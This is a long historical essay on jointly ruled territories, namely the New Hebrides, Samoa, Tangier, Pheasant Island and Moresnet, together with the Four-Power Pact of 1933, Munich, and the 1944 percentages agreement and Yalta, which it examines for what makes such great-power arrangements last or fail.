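Samuels praises the New Hebrides for respecting local traditions and leaving people room to govern themselves. The convention did require officials to respect native customs, and it gave islanders an official advocate in court. But Woodward (2014), in *A Political Memoir of the Anglo-French Condominium of the New Hebrides*, writes that the colony still had no representative body when he arrived as a junior British official in 1953. Islanders could not sit as assessors until a few years before independence. When they began to travel more widely in the 1960s, foreign immigration officers were puzzled by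 identity cards signed by two Resident Commissioners. Most villagers could ignore the government, Woodward adds, but that did not mean they governed themselves.

Woodward's account also explains why the arrangement lasted. After the First World War, Britain and France considered dividing the islands, or having one of them leave in exchange for something like an African colony, but both options looked harder than carrying on. Relations in Port Vila, the capital, were good in the 1950s. The two flags customarily flew at the same height. When the French moved their residence up the hill, an official telephoned to ask whether the British would mind the French flag flying higher, and Woodward told him they would not.

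Britain and France could also agree on decisions that harmed the islanders. In 1965 they attached two uninhabited islands, Matthew and Hunter, to French New Caledonia without consulting the people of the New Hebrides. *Chagos in the South Pacific* argues that this may have violated their right to self-determination. France and Vanuatu still dispute the islands.

The duplicate services did more lasting harm. Britain and France ran separate schools and hospitals, which left the islands with two educated groups who spoke different languages. Hansard records a minister telling the House of Lords that by 1980 politics had split between the Vanua'aku Party, whose members were mainly Protestant English speakers, and the Moderates, a group of mainly Catholic, French-speaking parties. The Vanua'aku Party, which wanted early independence, won the election of November 1979 under its leader, the Anglican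 priest Walter Lini.

In late May 1980 Jimmy Stevens, who led a movement for the return of land to its traditional owners, seized the main town on Espiritu Santo, the largest island in the New Hebrides, and declared a separate state called Vemarana. The Christian Science Monitor's *Yumi! Yumi! Revolt stirs island in South Pacific* put his following at 800 islanders and 50 French-speaking Europeans, and mentioned alleged backing from right-wing American interests. British and French troops landed together on 24 July, six days before independence, but did not end the revolt. The New Zealand newspaper The Press, in *P.N.G. troops for Vanuatu* (1980), suggested that the French did not want to offend French speakers on the island and the British did not want to offend the French. One British MP warned in Hansard that the two contingents might fight each other.

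Vanuatu became independent on schedule on 30 July, and Lini asked Papua New Guinea for help. Its soldiers moved into Stevens's headquarters at two in the morning and met almost no resistance. By that evening they had jailed 71 rebels, including Stevens, according to *Santo rebels Captured*, a report by the New Zealand news agency NZPA. A force of 110 infantrymen backed by one government had put down a rebellion that British and French troops had not. Vanuatu's constitution returned all land to its customary owners, which had been Stevens's stated aim.

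### Samoa, 1889–1899

Germany, Britain and the United States all had traders in Samoa and supported rival claimants to its kingship. In March 1889 seven of their warships were facing each other in Apia harbour when a storm wrecked or drove ashore all six German and American vessels. The governments were already preparing to negotiate. Their agreement of 14 June, the Berlin Act, declared Samoa independent and neutral and barred each power from exercising separate control.

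The powers restored a former king, Malietoa Laupepa, but real authority lay with foreigners. Samoans could elect their king by their own customs, but a chief justice decided any dispute over who was the rightful king, along with other disputes under the Act. The three governments chose the chief justice together, and if they could not agree, the king of Sweden and Norway would choose. A foreign president headed the council that ran Apia. A land commission gave Samoans some protection. Foreigners had claimed about 1.7 million acres, more than twice the area of the islands, and eventually kept about 8 per cent of that.

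The court in Samoa consisted of the chief justice alone, contrary to Samuels's claim that Samoa shows three partners can settle disputes by majority vote. The powers tested the chief justice's authority when Laupepa died in August 1898. Most of the chiefs favoured Mata'afa Iosefo, an experienced war leader, over Laupepa's young son, Tanumafili. On 31 December the chief justice, an American named William Chambers, ruled for Tanumafili, partly because Germany had insisted in 1889 that Mata'afa could never be king. By the time of the ruling, Germany had switched to supporting Mata'afa.

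Mata'afa's forces took Apia the next day, and the three consuls recognised his followers as a provisional government. In March an American admiral arrived and declared that government ended, and the German consul issued a counter-proclamation. British and American warships then shelled Mata'afa's positions and nearby villages, and landed men to fight for Tanumafili.

The Act had supplied a procedure for this dispute, and the chief justice had used it. The procedure failed because one partner would not support his ruling and the other two would enforce it only by shelling villages. In May each power sent a commissioner. The commissioners persuaded both sides to hand in their weapons, abolished the kingship and reported that only government by a single power could bring lasting order.

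The powers instead divided Samoa, without consulting the Samoans. Under treaties signed in November and December 1899, Germany took the larger western islands and the United States the eastern ones. Britain, which had just gone to war with the Boers in South Africa and wanted German goodwill, accepted Tonga, several of the Solomon Islands and a better border in West Africa. The western islands became independent in 1962, after nearly half a century under New Zealand's rule, while the eastern ones are still a US territory.

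### Tangier, 1923–1956

Tangier faces Spain across the Strait of Gibraltar. When France and Spain divided Morocco into protectorates in 1912, Britain did not want either of them to hold a port opposite its base at Gibraltar. The three powers signed a statute for the city and its surroundings on 18 December 1923, and Italy and several smaller countries joined later. The zone was neutral and unfortified.

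The Tangier statute recognised the sultan of Morocco as sovereign. His representative, the Mendoub, had authority over Moroccans and presided over a legislative assembly of 26 members. Moroccans made up most of the population but held only nine seats, filled by Muslims and Jews whom the Mendoub appointed. The other 17 belonged to foreign communities, with a fixed number for each nationality. A French administrator ran the government at first, with British and Spanish deputies. A Committee of Control above them, made up of the foreign consuls, decided by majority and could veto the assembly's laws. A Mixed Court, with judges from several of the powers, replaced most of the separate courts that consuls had run for their own nationals.

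Tangier's international institutions could outvote a dissatisfied member, but they had no army to restrain one. On 14 June 1940, the day German troops entered Paris, Spanish soldiers occupied the city on the pretext of protecting its neutrality. In November Spain abolished the institutions and joined Tangier to its own protectorate. France had just lost a war and Britain was fighting for survival, so neither tried to reverse the seizure.

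In August 1945 the victorious powers told Spain to leave Tangier, and its troops were gone by October. France and Britain restored the international zone with the United States as a full participant. They also offered the Soviet Union a place, but it refused to sit with Franco's Spain. The administrators now came from Portugal, the Netherlands and Belgium, which had little to gain in Morocco.

The powers that ran the restored zone never had another dispute as serious as the one in 1940, but Morocco was changing. Sultan Mohammed V called for a united country during a visit to Tangier in 1947, and nationalists rioted there in March 1952. France and Spain recognised Moroccan independence in the spring of 1956, which left the zone with little purpose. The powers ended it that October at a conference with Morocco, whose sovereignty they had acknowledged for 33 years.

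### Pheasant Island and what makes a condominium last

Pheasant Island, an uninhabited island about 200 metres long, lies in the river Bidasoa on the border between France and Spain. The two crowns made peace there in 1659, and their joint rule is usually dated from then, although they did not write joint ownership into a treaty until 1856. Under an agreement of 1901, Spain polices the island from February to July and France from August to January.

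Joint rule of the island seems to have lasted because there is so little to govern or fight over. The island has no residents to tax or try, and nothing on it is worth seizing. Each country governs it alone for six months at a time, so the two never have to agree on day-to-day decisions. The arrangement does not show that enemies can share land, because France and Spain have not fought a war since the treaty of 1856, though they fought several between 1659 and 1814.

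Moresnet, another shared territory on a European border, shows that an inhabited condominium can last. In 1816 Prussia and the Netherlands could not agree who owned a zinc mine and the village beside it, so they shared both, and Belgium took over the Dutch half after 1830. Residents had low taxes and cheap goods, and the original residents were exempt from military service. The French law code of 1815 stayed in force unless both governments agreed to change it, which spared them many negotiations. The arrangement lasted until Germany invaded Belgium in 1914 and annexed Moresnet the next year. The peace treaty of 1919 gave it to Belgium.

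Samuels finds that condominiums on a shared border have generally not lasted as long as colonial ones. But Moresnet, on a border, lasted longer than the colonial New Hebrides, and Pheasant Island, also on a border, has lasted longer than either, so distance from the rulers cannot be the main explanation for how long condominiums last. Andorra, between France and Spain, would be another exception if it counts as a condominium. Perkins (2014), in *Edification from the Andorran Model*, treats it as a condominium of more than eight centuries, but Samuels excludes it because one of its two rulers, the bishop of Urgell, is not a state. Andorra became independent in 1993 and kept the bishop and the French president as joint heads of state.

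Low stakes explain these cases better. Moresnet's zinc ran out, and the New Hebrides never mattered enough to London or Paris to justify the trouble of dividing them. Lauterpacht was therefore only half right. Britain and France were on good terms for most of the New Hebrides condominium, yet they kept the awkward arrangement because any simpler arrangement required someone to give something up.

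### Endings from above and below

| Territory | How the rulers could settle a disagreement | What brought the end | Who received the territory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schleswig and Holstein | No procedure | Austria and Prussia went to war | Prussia |
| Samoa | A chief justice appointed by the powers | The powers backed rival kings | Germany and the United States |
| Sudan | The British governor-general decided | Sudanese leaders chose independence | Sudan |
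| New Hebrides | A neutral president of the Joint Court, until 1939 | An elected island government took over | Vanuatu |
| Tangier | Majority votes among the consuls | Morocco became independent | Morocco |

Joint rule in Schleswig-Holstein and Samoa ended when the ruling powers quarrelled, and one or more of them took the territory. Before these quarrels, the inhabitants of Holstein had demanded an assembly and Samoans had fought over the succession. But neither population had a way to use the breakdown among the powers to gain self-government, and no outside power was willing to help.

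Pressure from the inhabitants ended the other three between 1956 and 1980, when empires were breaking up around the world. Britain and France would very probably have left the New Hebrides in those decades even if either had ruled alone, but joint rule affected how the powers left. In Sudan, the partners' rivalry helped the inhabitants, because Britain and Egypt each offered self-determination, hoping to defeat the other. In the New Hebrides, the rivalry had divided the inhabitants into two language groups before independence, and it left the departing powers unable to act firmly against a revolt.

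## The Four-Power Pact of 1933 and the resistance of smaller states

Unlike the Samoans and New Hebrideans under great-power rule, the small states of Europe had seats in the League of Nations by the 1930s and could vote against the great powers there. When Benito Mussolini proposed in March 1933 that Italy, Britain, France and Germany manage Europe's disputes together, those states could object that he was taking away a right they already held.

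### Directorates and the League

A concert can settle the affairs of other states, as the great powers did at Berlin in 1878, without a wider organisation that makes those states the powers' formal equals. A directorate is a small group of states that claims to decide for the rest. It works inside or around such an organisation, so its decisions conflict with the organisation's rules.

Every member had one vote in the League's Assembly. The great powers had permanent seats on the smaller Council, alongside elected members. Important decisions in either body normally required unanimity. Article 19 of the Covenant, the League's founding treaty, let the Assembly advise members to reconsider treaties that had become outdated. A state that stood to lose land could probably block even this advice.

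In December 1933 a British opposition speaker, recorded in Hansard, warned against turning the League into "an instrument for the hegemony of a few great Powers". Small states objected to the Security Council veto on similar grounds in 1945.

### Mussolini's draft

Mussolini gave his draft to the British, French and German ambassadors on 18 March 1933, while the British prime minister, Ramsay MacDonald, was visiting Rome. Hull's *Memorandum by the Secretary of State* records, for the US government, a French summary of the draft's four main articles.

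The first article committed the four powers to a common policy for keeping the peace and to getting other European states to adopt it. The second confirmed the principle of revising the peace treaties that had followed the First World War. It cited the League Covenant, but the four powers could agree on a change before the League Assembly discussed it.

The Treaty of Versailles had limited the German army to 100,000 men, and in December 1932 the other powers had accepted in principle that Germany should have equal rights in arms. Under the draft's third article, Germany would reach equality in stages, each by agreement with the other three powers. The same would apply to Austria, Hungary and Bulgaria.

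In the fourth article, the four powers promised to take a common line on political and economic questions. The first version extended this to the colonies, but the Italians soon dropped that clause, their ambassador in Paris told an American diplomat (Davis, *Memorandum by the Chairman of the American Delegation to the Disarmament Conference*). The pact was to last ten years.

Mussolini wanted Italy to rank with the leading powers, and he supported Hungary, which had lost about two-thirds of its territory after the war. He may also have had Poland's borders in mind. In *Polska dyplomacja wobec próby stworzenia dyrektoriatu mocarstw w 1933 r*, Żukowski compares several versions of Mussolini's talk with MacDonald that Polish diplomats heard. In one, Mussolini went over a map of Europe, starting with Pomerania and Silesia, and said the situation "cannot last and must go". In another, he did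 not mention Polish Pomerania to the British but had earlier suggested giving Germany a strip ten kilometres wide across Polish territory. Żukowski thinks Mussolini told each government something different.

MacDonald mainly wanted to save the Disarmament Conference in Geneva. According to Hansard, he told the Commons that it was in "grave danger" of collapse. Adolf Hitler, chancellor for less than two months, wanted border changes and a larger army but was too weak to force either. France had the least to gain, though its ambassador in Rome, Henry de Jouvenel, hoped for better relations with Italy. *The Ambassador in Italy (Long) to the Acting Secretary of State* (1933) reports that Jouvenel wanted Britain, France and Italy to reach agreement first, so that Germany would have to join on their terms. Mussolini insisted on including Germany from the start, which meant that France might have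 to face the other three alone.

### How Poland and the Little Entente fought it

Poland and the members of the Little Entente had the most to fear. Czechoslovakia, Romania and Yugoslavia had formed the Entente in 1920–21 to stop Hungary from recovering its lost land. France had treaties with all four states.

The Little Entente's council publicly condemned the pact on 23 March. Poland's new ambassador to Italy resigned the next day in protest, and the Polish foreign minister, Józef Beck, kept the Italian ambassador in Warsaw waiting until May for a meeting. On 5 April Beck told the French ambassador that Poland would ignore any decision the powers made about it. He said Poland would abandon diplomacy and fight if anyone tried to take even a scrap of its land.

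France was the obvious government for Poland to press. Beck acted first against Italy, which he considered the weakest of the four powers, but Żukowski argues convincingly that France was weaker because it had the most to lose. The Polish ambassador in Paris reported that the French press had never been so friendly to Poland. Yet Beck cancelled a visit there on 25 March, apparently because France had agreed to negotiate.

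The Yugoslav foreign minister thought that Poland and the Little Entente could greatly influence France if they acted together, but they never acted together. Beck planned a trip to Prague and wanted to visit Budapest as well, although the Little Entente existed to contain Hungary. Poland wanted a military alliance with Czechoslovakia, which preferred only a pact of friendship. Each government thought that Germany would attack the other country first.

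France still secured much of what the Little Entente wanted. On 10 April it sent the other three powers a counter-draft that tied treaty revision to the Covenant's guarantee of existing borders. After France pressed it to do so, the Little Entente accepted the French version on 30 May.

Poland refused to accept the pact. Beck turned down a French offer to exchange notes on the meaning of Article 19, and after the powers initialled the pact in June, he declared that no decision taken under it would bind Poland. His government wanted to protect Poland's status as well as its borders. The Polish ambassador in Paris had warned that a four-power pact would push Poland out of the group of great powers, and US State Department papers from 1935 describe Poland as "vain enough" to demand recognition as one.

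### The text of July 1933

The four powers initialled the pact on 7 June and signed it in Rome on 15 July.

| Subject | Draft of March | Text signed in July |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | The four pursue a common policy and get others to adopt it | The four consult each other and work for cooperation among all powers, within the League |
| Treaty revision | The four confirm the principle | The four may discuss how to apply Articles 10, 16 and 19 of the Covenant, but only the League can decide |
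| German arms | Germany reaches equality in stages agreed among the four | The four may return to questions that the Disarmament Conference leaves open |
| Other common policy | Political and economic questions, at first including the colonies | Economic questions affecting Europe |
| States outside the pact | No guarantee of their rights | The preamble says that no state's rights can change without its consent |

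Article 10 of the Covenant protected members' territory against aggression, and Article 16 provided for sanctions. The French placed both beside Article 19, giving defenders of existing borders as much to cite as those who wanted to change them.

The clause on consent, reproduced in ibiblio's *Events Leading Up to World War II*, was the smaller states' clearest gain. The British foreign secretary, Sir John Simon, cited it when he tried to reassure Poland and the Little Entente, according to *Four-Power Pact*, a New Zealand newspaper report on Papers Past. Hansard records that when an MP asked him to print the original text beside the final version, he replied that this would not be desirable. The American magazine Time called the final text "emasculated beyond recognition". Mussolini had accepted every change, and Long's contacts in Rome thought his one idea was "to get something done".

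### Why the pact never took effect

Britain and Italy ratified the pact, according to Żukowski. On 14 October 1933, before the French parliament had acted, Germany withdrew from the Disarmament Conference and announced that it would leave the League. Because the pact operated through the League, it then had little purpose, and France did not ratify it.

Many people at the time credited the smaller states with defeating Mussolini's plan. Papers Past's *Peace of Europe*, a newspaper report of the signing, attributed the plan's revision to the Little Entente and Poland. Żukowski is more doubtful. He thinks the four powers wanted a pact so badly that they would have ignored a Polish veto, and they did sign over Poland's objections.

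The smaller states probably influenced the changes less through their protests than through their existing treaties with France. On 21 March, two days before the Little Entente's statement, French ministers told the British that France's obligations to Poland and the Little Entente made a "board of four powers" hard to imagine. France was the main obstacle to the March draft. Britain had welcomed it, and Mussolini told American diplomats that Germany had been willing to sign, according to the US State Department.

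The pact's end had more to do with German arms. In May Germany proposed amendments that the other three powers would not support. In early June France complained that the text reaffirmed German equality without a German promise to rearm only by agreement. The powers reached agreement by making the clause vaguer, but the US State Department's *List of Papers* shows that the German ambassador in Rome objected to France's interpretation three days after the pact was initialled.

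The two explanations are connected, because a pact that offered Germany no border changes also gave it little reason to stay. But the March draft would probably have failed too, because it allowed Germany to rearm only in stages that France accepted, and Hitler said he left the League because Germany was refused immediate equality.

The campaign against the pact also harmed those who waged it. Poland trusted France less afterwards and sought its own understanding with Germany. Poland and Germany signed a declaration of non-aggression in January 1934, which eased Germany's isolation while it rearmed.

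### Munich, September 1938

Five years later the same four powers did impose terms on a small state that was not at the table. Hitler demanded the Sudetenland, the Czechoslovak border region that held about three million German speakers and most of the country's fortifications. In the early hours of 21 September 1938, British and French envoys told President Edvard Beneš that France would not fight for Czechoslovakia if he refused to give up the region. He gave in, but Hitler then demanded a faster transfer on harsher terms.

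Hitler, Mussolini, the British prime minister Neville Chamberlain and the French prime minister Édouard Daladier met in Munich on 29 September 1938. Two Czechoslovak diplomats waited in a hotel until after midnight, when they received the agreement and learned that the powers did not expect a reply. German troops would occupy the Sudetenland between 1 and 10 October. Britain and France promised to guarantee the new borders, and Germany and Italy said they would do so once Czechoslovakia had settled Polish and Hungarian claims. If those claims were still unsettled after three months, the four heads of government would meet again.

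Time's *Four Chiefs, One Peace* traced the Munich meeting back to the pact of 1933. Daladier was also prime minister in 1933, and according to Long he responded to Mussolini's draft by saying, "That's what you get when MacDonald travels around Europe." His objections had influence because France was then much stronger than Germany.

By 1938 Germany had conscription, a large air force and troops in the Rhineland, the region beside France that the Treaty of Versailles had required it to leave undefended. France could help its eastern allies only by attacking a rearmed Germany, and its leaders would not do that without a British commitment to fight. The annexation of Austria in March had also put German troops on Czechoslovakia's southern border. Mussolini had sent soldiers to the Austrian frontier in 1934 to deter Hitler, but he was now Hitler's partner.

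Country Studies' *Eduard Benes* blames the Locarno agreements of 1925, which guaranteed Germany's western border and made it harder for France to help its allies by attacking there. But Locarno was already in force in 1933, so it cannot explain why France protected its allies' interests then and abandoned one of them in 1938.

The allies no longer supported each other either. Romania and Yugoslavia had promised to defend Czechoslovakia against Hungary, not Germany. Poland had fought hardest against the idea that four powers could dispose of an absent state's territory, but on 30 September it sent Prague an ultimatum demanding the district of Teschen and occupied the district within days.

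The four powers had no more in common at Munich than in 1933. Britain and France wanted to satisfy Germany and avoid a war, while Hitler wanted to destroy Czechoslovakia and was angry at having to accept less. They could still impose terms on Czechoslovakia because none of them would defend it and it would not fight alone. But the terms would last only if Germany kept them or the others enforced them.

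The four-power supervision promised at Munich in September 1938 soon lapsed. On 2 November Germany and Italy redrew the border between Czechoslovakia and Hungary without Britain or France. On 15 March 1939 German troops entered Prague. Chamberlain told the Commons that Slovakia's declaration of independence the day before had ended the state whose borders Britain had meant to guarantee. On 31 March he promised Poland British and French help if it resisted an attack on its independence.

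## Spheres of influence: the percentages agreement and Yalta

In the summer of 1939 the Soviet Union negotiated with Britain and France about an alliance against Germany. When the talks broke down in August, the Soviet leader, Joseph Stalin, made a bargain with Hitler instead. A secret protocol to the German–Soviet treaty of 23 August divided Poland between them and assigned Finland, Estonia and Latvia to the Soviet side. A second protocol five weeks later added Lithuania. Each government agreed not to interfere on the other's side of the line, and they had no plan to run any of these countries together.

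### What makes an area a sphere

For an area to be a sphere of influence, other powers must accept it as one. They can do so in writing, as Germany and the Soviet Union did, or tacitly, by staying out and expecting the same in return. Roberts (1999), in *Ideology, calculation, and improvisation*, found in Russian archives that Soviet officials began treating Greece as part of Britain's sphere in 1943, although no treaty required it. An area that a power holds with troops over its rivals' objections becomes a sphere in the strict sense only if the rivals stop contesting it.

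Spheres of influence accepted in writing do not always last the longest. The German-Soviet pact of 1939 was, according to Roberts, the only explicit and formal spheres agreement that Moscow made during the war, and Germany invaded the Soviet Union 22 months later.

Powers that divide an area avoid the constant bargaining of joint rule, but each has to tolerate what the other does to the people under its control.

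Some Soviet planners thought the great powers could divide the world and still manage it together. In October 1943 Maxim Litvinov, a former foreign minister, argued in an internal report that a new world organisation could keep the peace only if the world was also divided into American, British and Soviet zones. He thought that separating their interests would give the three powers less to quarrel about and allow them to cooperate on restraining Germany. Another senior official, Solomon Lozovsky, expected conflict with the capitalist powers however the world was divided.

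The Allies had set a precedent in Italy, which surrendered in 1943. Stalin proposed that the three powers control the occupation jointly, but the British and Americans, whose armies were there, gave him only an advisory role.

### Churchill and Stalin in Moscow, October 1944

A year later the Red Army was in Romania and Bulgaria and was entering Hungary, while British troops were landing in Greece. Britain had suggested that summer that the Soviet Union have a free hand in Romania and Britain have one in Greece. The Soviets wanted American consent first and backed away when the United States objected that the plan looked like spheres of influence. Winston Churchill, the British prime minister, flew to Moscow to try again in person.

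President Franklin Roosevelt was a month away from an election and couldn't attend the talks. In a telegram of 4 October, printed in the *Roosevelt Papers*, he told Stalin that there was "literally no question, political or military" in which the United States had no interest. He said he would treat the talks as preliminary, and that his ambassador, Averell Harriman, could observe but not commit him. He told Harriman privately that he wanted "complete freedom of action" afterwards. Stalin complained to Churchill that the telegram left their two countries too few rights.

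Churchill and Stalin met at the Kremlin on the night of 9 October, without Harriman. According to Churchill's memoirs, he wrote a list of countries and percentages on half a sheet of paper, and Stalin ticked it. Churchill then wondered whether people might think it cynical to settle the fate of millions so casually and suggested burning the paper, but Stalin told him to keep it.

The official British record omits the paper. It records Churchill and Stalin agreeing that Britain should have "the first say" in Greece, as Russia did in Romania, and Churchill advising against the phrase "dividing into spheres" because it might shock the Americans. But the Soviet minutes, quoted in the notes to LSE's *Record of the meeting at the Kremlin, Moscow* (1944), record Churchill producing a "rather dirty and rough paper" on the distribution of influence. The next day the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav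 Molotov, also referred to percentages as an idea from that meeting. Churchill therefore didn't invent the list for his memoirs.

It is less clear what Stalin's tick committed him to. Roberts calls the agreement "more mythical than real", and cites Albert Resis's 1978 article among the studies that question Churchill's account of it. Churchill took the agreement seriously. In March 1945 he wrote to Roosevelt that the October understanding made it awkward for him to protest about Romania, because Stalin had kept his side of it in Greece.

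### Bargaining over a percentage

On 10 October, Molotov and the British foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, haggled over three of the five countries, as the Wilson Center's *Record of Meeting at the Kremlin, Moscow on 10 October 1944* (1944) shows. The first column of figures below comes from the International Churchill Society's *Dividing the Balkans* (2015).

| Country | Soviet share on Churchill's list | Molotov's first bid, 10 October | Soviet share after talks on 11 October |
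|---|---|---|---|
| Romania | 90% | Not reopened | 90% |
| Greece | 10% | Not reopened | 10% |
| Yugoslavia | 50% | 75% | 50% |
| Hungary | 50% | 75% | 80% |
| Bulgaria | 75% | 90% | 80% |

Molotov argued that the Red Army was losing men in Hungary and would not understand an even split. On Bulgaria, Eden replied that Britain had been at war with the country for three years, whereas the Soviet Union had been at war with it for 48 hours. Molotov offered Britain half the influence in Yugoslavia in return for 90 per cent in Bulgaria for the Soviet Union. Eden said that he "did not know much about these percentages" and only wanted more of a say in Bulgaria than Britain had in Romania, where its officers merely observed.

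Neither man defined the percentages, and Molotov used them in at least two ways. For Bulgaria, he used them to mean each power's weight in the Allied Control Commission, which would supervise the country until a peace treaty. Eden wanted the three powers to share control after Germany's defeat, with a permanent Soviet chairman. Molotov objected that this would give each power 33 per cent, plus one for the chairman, leaving the Soviet Union with "34 percent instead of 90 percent". For Yugoslavia, he explained a 60/40 split geographically, with less Soviet interest on the coast and more inland.

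A voting body can't easily put an 80/20 split of influence into practice. Under majority rule, the partner with 80 per cent always gets its way, and if decisions must be unanimous, the partner with 20 per cent can block everything. The negotiators eventually wrote about chairmen and commanders instead. *Maloney to Department of External Affairs* (Maloney, 1944), an Australian diplomatic cable, reported on 12 October that a joint commission would operate in Bulgaria. Moscow told its own diplomats, in LSE's *From the circular telegram of the USSR People's Commissariat for Foreign Affairs* (1944), that the Soviet command would lead the Bulgarian commission until Germany surrendered and that a Soviet officer would chair it afterwards. The telegram does not mention percentages of influence. Molotov had also written to Eden that the Soviet command must keep the leading role after the surrender.

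None of the five countries had a representative at the meeting. The Poles did come to Moscow, because Churchill wanted their prime minister in exile, Stanisław Mikołajczyk, to reach a settlement with the committee of Polish communists and allies that Stalin supported. Wilson Center's *Record of Meeting at the Kremlin, Moscow, 9 October 1944* (1944) records Churchill as saying that, with British and Russian agreement, the exiles could "be forced to settle". The version published by LSE has "persuaded" instead of "forced". Mikołajczyk asked for half the posts in a joint government. The committee offered a quarter and the post of prime minister, and he left without an agreement.

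### What Yalta decided

Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin met at Yalta, in Crimea, from 4 to 11 February 1945. They confirmed zones of occupation in Germany and settled how the future Security Council would vote. They promised self-government in both of their agreements on eastern Europe. They signed no agreement to divide Europe, though people often say they divided it at Yalta.

The agreement on Poland moved the country's eastern border west, roughly to the Curzon Line, a boundary a British foreign secretary had proposed in 1920. Stalin had already recognised his Polish clients as the provisional government. The three leaders agreed that this government should be "reorganized on a broader democratic basis" with other Poles from inside and outside Poland, and should hold "free and unfettered elections" as soon as possible. Molotov and the British and American ambassadors were to consult the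 Poles in Moscow. The text didn't set an election date, specify how many posts non-communists would get or provide for observers. Admiral William Leahy, Roosevelt's chief of staff, complained that the Russians could stretch the agreement all the way to Washington without technically breaking it. Roosevelt answered that it was the best he could do for Poland.

In the Declaration on Liberated Europe, excerpted in EDSITEment's *Sources of Discord, 1945-1946* (2018), the three powers promised to help freed peoples form representative governments and hold elections. An American draft would have obliged them to set up "appropriate machinery" when conditions in a country required it. At Soviet urging, the final text required them only to consult, and only when all three thought action necessary, so any one of them could block consultation even when it was the one accused of breaking the declaration.

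The clearest bargain over spheres of influence at Yalta concerned Asia. In return for joining the war against Japan, the Soviet Union would regain a naval base in north-east China, and the three leaders recognised its "pre-eminent interests" in a nearby port and the railways of Manchuria. They had not consulted China, and Roosevelt agreed to obtain China's consent later.

### Greece, Romania and Poland

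Stalin's restraint in Greece is the best evidence that the October bargain affected behaviour. In December 1944 fighting broke out in Athens between British troops and the communist-led resistance, which controlled much of the country. Stalin sent the resistance no help and did not publicly criticise Britain, and during the fighting he agreed to send an ambassador to the government the British were defending. The International Churchill Society credits him with honouring the agreement. But Soviet officials had regarded Greece as part of Britain's sphere since 1943, and Stalin had no army there, so he might have stayed out without the agreement. Staying out also gave him a useful argument, and he and Molotov answered complaints about eastern Europe by pointing to Greece.

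Romania was the other half of the exchange. On 27 February 1945, sixteen days after the Yalta conference ended, the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Andrei Vyshinsky, arrived in Bucharest and told King Michael to dismiss his government. At their next meeting he gave the king about two hours to do it. On 6 March the king appointed a cabinet led by Petru Groza, an ally of the communists, with communists in charge of the police.

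This was consistent with 90 per cent Soviet influence but plainly broke the promise of representative government. Washington asked for consultation under the Yalta declaration, and Molotov refused. Roosevelt told Churchill that Romania was a poor test case, because the Russians had controlled it from the start and needed it for their supply lines.

Poland, which Churchill's list had left out, was the test case. The Moscow talks stalled over whether "reorganized" meant a new government or a few additions to the old one. In March 1945 the Soviet police invited sixteen leaders of the Polish underground to negotiate and arrested them. President Harry Truman, who took office after Roosevelt died on 12 April, told Molotov bluntly to keep the agreement. Stalin replied the next day that Britain hadn't consulted him about the governments of Belgium and Greece, and that Poland mattered as much to Soviet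 security as those countries did to British security.

The Western powers eventually accepted additions to the existing Polish government. Mikołajczyk joined as a deputy prime minister in June, communists and their allies kept most of the posts, and Britain and the United States recognised the government on 5 July. It held elections in January 1947, after arresting many of Mikołajczyk's candidates, and announced that its bloc had won 80 per cent of the vote. Mikołajczyk fled Poland that October.

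The percentages were a worse guide to the other countries. Hungary, where the Soviet share was 80 per cent, held a free election in November 1945 in which the communists won only 17 per cent of the vote, though they later broke up the winning party. Yugoslavia, where the Soviet share was 50 per cent, became a one-party communist state almost at once, because Josip Broz Tito's partisans held the country and had no reason to respect an agreement they had not made. Stalin didn't control them, and in 1948 he had Yugoslavia expelled from the organisation of communist parties he had set up the year before.

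### From Greece to Prague, 1947–1948

In February 1947 the British government told Washington that it could no longer afford to support Greece, where communists had begun a new civil war, or Turkey. On 12 March Truman asked Congress for $400 million for the two countries and said the United States must support free peoples resisting "armed minorities" or outside pressure. This principle, which became known as the Truman Doctrine, had no geographical limit, although the money was for countries on the Western side of the line.

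The Marshall Plan raised the question of the line between the spheres more directly. In June 1947 the American secretary of state, George Marshall, offered aid for European recovery, including in the east. Molotov went to Paris to discuss it and walked out in early July, objecting to a joint programme that would have given outsiders a say in national economies. Czechoslovakia, which had a coalition government and no Soviet garrison, had accepted an invitation to the next conference. Stalin summoned its ministers to Moscow, and the government withdrew its acceptance.

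The Czechoslovak communists had won 38 per cent of the vote in a free election in 1946 and held the premiership and the interior ministry. In February 1948 twelve non-communist ministers resigned over appointments to the police, hoping to force new elections. The communists filled the streets with supporters and armed workers, and on 25 February President Edvard Beneš accepted a government they controlled. He had also yielded to the great powers in 1938. The US Congress passed the Marshall Plan five weeks after the communists took control.

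Roberts describes these years as a spiral in which each side's precautions confirmed the other's fears. He thinks Stalin wanted friendly governments on his borders and continued cooperation with the West. Moscow linked this aim to a hope that communists would lead broad left-wing coalitions across all of Europe, and Western governments saw that hope as a plan for subversion.

### Why the wartime partners fell out

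The argument that Soviet policy was expansionist starts with Stalin's remark to a group of communists in 1945 that whoever occupied a country would impose its own social system there. American Foreign Relations' *Cold War Evolution and Interpretations* reports that nothing in the archives opened since the 1990s contradicts this, and that he dismissed the Yalta declaration as "algebra". He also sought gains beyond the countries his armies had conquered. In 1945 he demanded bases in the Turkish Straits, and in 1946 he kept troops in northern Iran past an agreed deadline. The Turkish claim was not entirely unexpected, because Churchill had told him in October 1944 that Russia had "a right and moral claim" to better terms in the Straits. Stalin gave way on both when he met resistance, and he allowed Finland to remain a democracy. He seems to have wanted firm control of a belt of countries and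 whatever else he could get without much resistance.

Others blame the West for going back on a division it had accepted. In a discussion of Martin Herz's book on the origins of the Cold War, The New York Review of Books points out that the main disputes of 1945 were all deep inside the Soviet military zone and that American leaders weren't yet much worried about communism in western Europe. The British and Americans had also kept the Soviet Union out of Italy. The charge of double standards is fair, but the record doesn't show that the West broke a promise. Roosevelt had reserved his position before the Moscow meeting, and Stalin had signed the Yalta texts that the Americans invoked. Truman didn't suddenly reverse Roosevelt's policy either, and American Heritage's *We Can’t Do Business With Stalin* also rejects the claim that he did. Roosevelt had warned Stalin on 1 April that a thinly disguised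 continuation of the existing Polish government would be unacceptable.

The University of Groningen's *Origins of the Cold War* emphasises the wording of the Yalta agreement on eastern Europe, which each side could read in its own way. A freely elected Polish government would probably have been unfriendly to Moscow, so Poland's government could not be both "free" and "friendly". But Leahy's complaint shows that the Americans knew the text was loose when they signed it, so the vague wording did more to postpone the quarrel than to cause it.

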